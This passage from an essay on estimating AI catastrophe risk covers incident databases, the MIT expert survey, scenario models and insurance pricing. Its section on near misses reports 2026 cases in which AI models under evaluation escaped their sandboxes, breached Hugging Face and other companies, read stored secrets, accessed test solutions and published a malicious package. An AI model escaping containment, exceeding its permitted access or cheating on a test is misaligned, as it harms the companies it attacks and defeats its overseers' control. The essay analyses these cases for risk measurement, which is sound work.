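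The worked example has a separate problem. It uses the potential V = x³ − cx, where x is the state of the system and a stable state is a minimum of V. V has a minimum at x = √(c/3) when c is positive, but no minimum when c is negative. The example therefore has no safe state below the threshold at c = 0, and above it the stable state moves away from zero continuously instead of jumping.

If losses occur only after a crossing, the chance of a loss above any level cannot exceed the chance of crossing. An operator who could measure c and keep it well below c* could therefore limit the risk without knowing γ. But Perrier leaves open what c would represent and does not test the model on data. The model shows that a heavy tail can arise without smaller losses first as a warning, but not that AI systems behave this way.

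### Near misses and the escapes of 2026

Near misses could give evidence about dangerous mechanisms before those mechanisms cause much harm. Wei and Heim include near misses in their working definition of an incident, but these events rate low on a scale based on actual harm, however close they came to disaster.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox meant to isolate them from other systems. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they accessed solutions to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems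 during testing.

The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. The database has a single record for the breach, although the agents also broke into other companies' services. Its *AI agent system developers* page lists three records for Anthropic's tests, one for each model involved. One of those models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

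The OECD monitor has at least five entries that cover the Hugging Face breach, and their labels conflict. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the breach as an AI incident with actual harm and as disruption of critical infrastructure, but notes that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) recorded the breach again, also as an incident. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), both from August, combine it with escapes at other companies.

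The fifth entry, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), has the label "hazard" on the grounds that no harm occurred, although according to its summary the breach disrupted Hugging Face's operations. The automatic classifier probably based this label on the article's main subject, a new mode for OpenAI's coding tool. An analyst who counted only incidents would drop this entry but still count the same breach up to four times.

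None of these records has a severity that a tail estimator can use. On MIT FutureTech's scale, brief and localized disruption of infrastructure is level 1, and significant local disruption is level 2. A breach that the victim contained within days would probably get one of those ratings. The AIID also lists a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool. That loss is about 250 times the $25.6 million scam mentioned earlier, and it would dominate any tail fitted to AI losses. The escapes might not pass the threshold, although they are much better evidence than the Binance breach about whether developers can contain their models.

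An analyst would estimate the probability of catastrophe from near misses by multiplying the rate of escapes by the chance that an escape becomes catastrophic. Incident records can help estimate the rate, but they provide little information about that chance. After six escapes without a catastrophe, the chance per escape could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 escapes without a catastrophe, assuming they were independent and equally dangerous. Someone could therefore see the 2026 cases as evidence that people usually contain escapes or that worse ones are coming, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which view is right.

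The observed rate also depends on which companies disclose their failures. The research organisation METR grades the severity of AI agent incidents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's publications and three from OpenAI's. That difference may simply mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not notice or report.

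### Which claims can other evidence support?

Analysts can also use expert surveys, scenario models and insurers' methods. The table compares these with the sources already discussed.

| Evidence | Lower bound on harm so far | Comparison between types of harm | Rate of moderately larger events | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Yes, once checked | Only if reporting is similar | Yes, if the threshold and unit are clear | No |
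| Near misses | Only for how often safeguards fail | No | No | No, without the chance of escalation |
| Reference classes | No | No | No | A very wide starting range |
| Expert survey | No | Yes, as expert opinion | No, it does not count events | Yes, as expert opinion |
| Scenario models | No | Yes, if built the same way | Yes, if data exist for each step | Only under the model's assumptions |
| Insurers' methods | For claims paid | For insured losses | Yes, up to the policy limit | No |

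#### The MIT expert survey

The expert survey is the only source here that gives probabilities of catastrophe for many AI risks. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. After each round they could read the others' reasons and revise their answers. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

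The table shows the average probability of the top level for the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Business as usual" means no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" means cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
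| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | at least 5% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. Even with mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

These probabilities include outcomes other than a million deaths. An outcome also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion or caused an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. The probabilities also cover all harm from a risk over five years, whereas a tail index describes the size of single events. Thousands of ordinary frauds could together pass $100 billion even if none were extreme.

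The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how accurate the experts are. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They acknowledge that the participants are AI risk specialists with no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

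Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. A Pareto tail could account for the gap. If the probability of a disaster with over a million deaths were 21.5%, the probability of one with over 800 million would be about 0.03% for γ = 1 and 0.25% for γ = 1.5. The two sets of figures are therefore less contradictory than they look, though this doesn't show that either group is right, especially since the survey included harms other than deaths.

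The 24 probabilities can't be added up. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but it could be close to 10% if all 18 described the same few scenarios.

When *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) presented the survey results, Vasco Grilo asked whether the experts' probabilities would change much if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If not, the experts might be attributing to AI dangers that would exist without it. The survey didn't include the broader question, so we can't tell from its results. Its ranking of risks is probably more reliable than its absolute probabilities, although the order of the top few is uncertain because their intervals overlap.

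A tail estimate can help test such beliefs. If 50 AI losses a year exceed $1 million, a 21% chance of at least one loss above $100 billion within five years would require a γ of about 1.65, which is within the range researchers have found for cyber losses. With γ = 1, the chance would be only about 0.25%. An expert who gives a figure near 21% for losses of this kind should be able to explain why the tail is so heavy, or which new mechanism would cause the loss.

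#### Scenario models

A scenario model divides a possible catastrophe into steps, such as an agent escaping, acquiring resources and disabling a critical service, and estimates the chance of each step given the previous ones. It can include mechanisms that have never caused a recorded incident. The near misses of 2026 provide some evidence about the first step.

But small disagreements about the probability of each step multiply. If a scenario has five steps, each with a probability between 10% and 50%, its overall probability can be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32. An analyst can still use the model to compare safeguards, since halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole scenario. The total can overstate the risk of catastrophe, because the guesses for the steps may be too high, or understate it, because the model leaves out other routes.

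When experts choose γ by judgment, as in the robotic warehouse model from the first section, users can work out what follows from that choice, but the model's results are not evidence that the choice was right.

#### Insurers' methods

Wei and Heim say that incident reports can be used to estimate risks for insurance policies. Insurers can work with a poorly known tail because a policy limit caps each payment. Suppose a policy pays the full loss up to $10 million, and losses above $1 million follow a Pareto distribution. Raising γ from 0.7 to 1.5 then increases the average payment for such a loss from $2.5 million to $4.5 million, which is less than double. The same change makes a loss above $1 billion about 190 times as likely.

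Because a policy limit caps what the insurer pays, a premium can be roughly right even when the insurer knows very little about catastrophes. A low premium is therefore no evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. The limit applies to each policy separately, so if one model failure hits 10,000 customers with policies limited to $10 million each, the insurer could owe $100 billion. Claims from separate small incidents would not show how likely that is.
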